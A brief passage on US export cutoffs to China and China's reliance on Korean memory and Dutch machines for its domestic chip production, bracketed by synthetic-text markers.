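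The United States has already imposed several cutoffs on China, which makes the insurance of domestic production much easier to justify, even if China gives up 17 to 77 per cent of the computing power it could otherwise have. But some of China's domestic production so far still depends on Korean memory and Dutch machines, and the memory runs out first.
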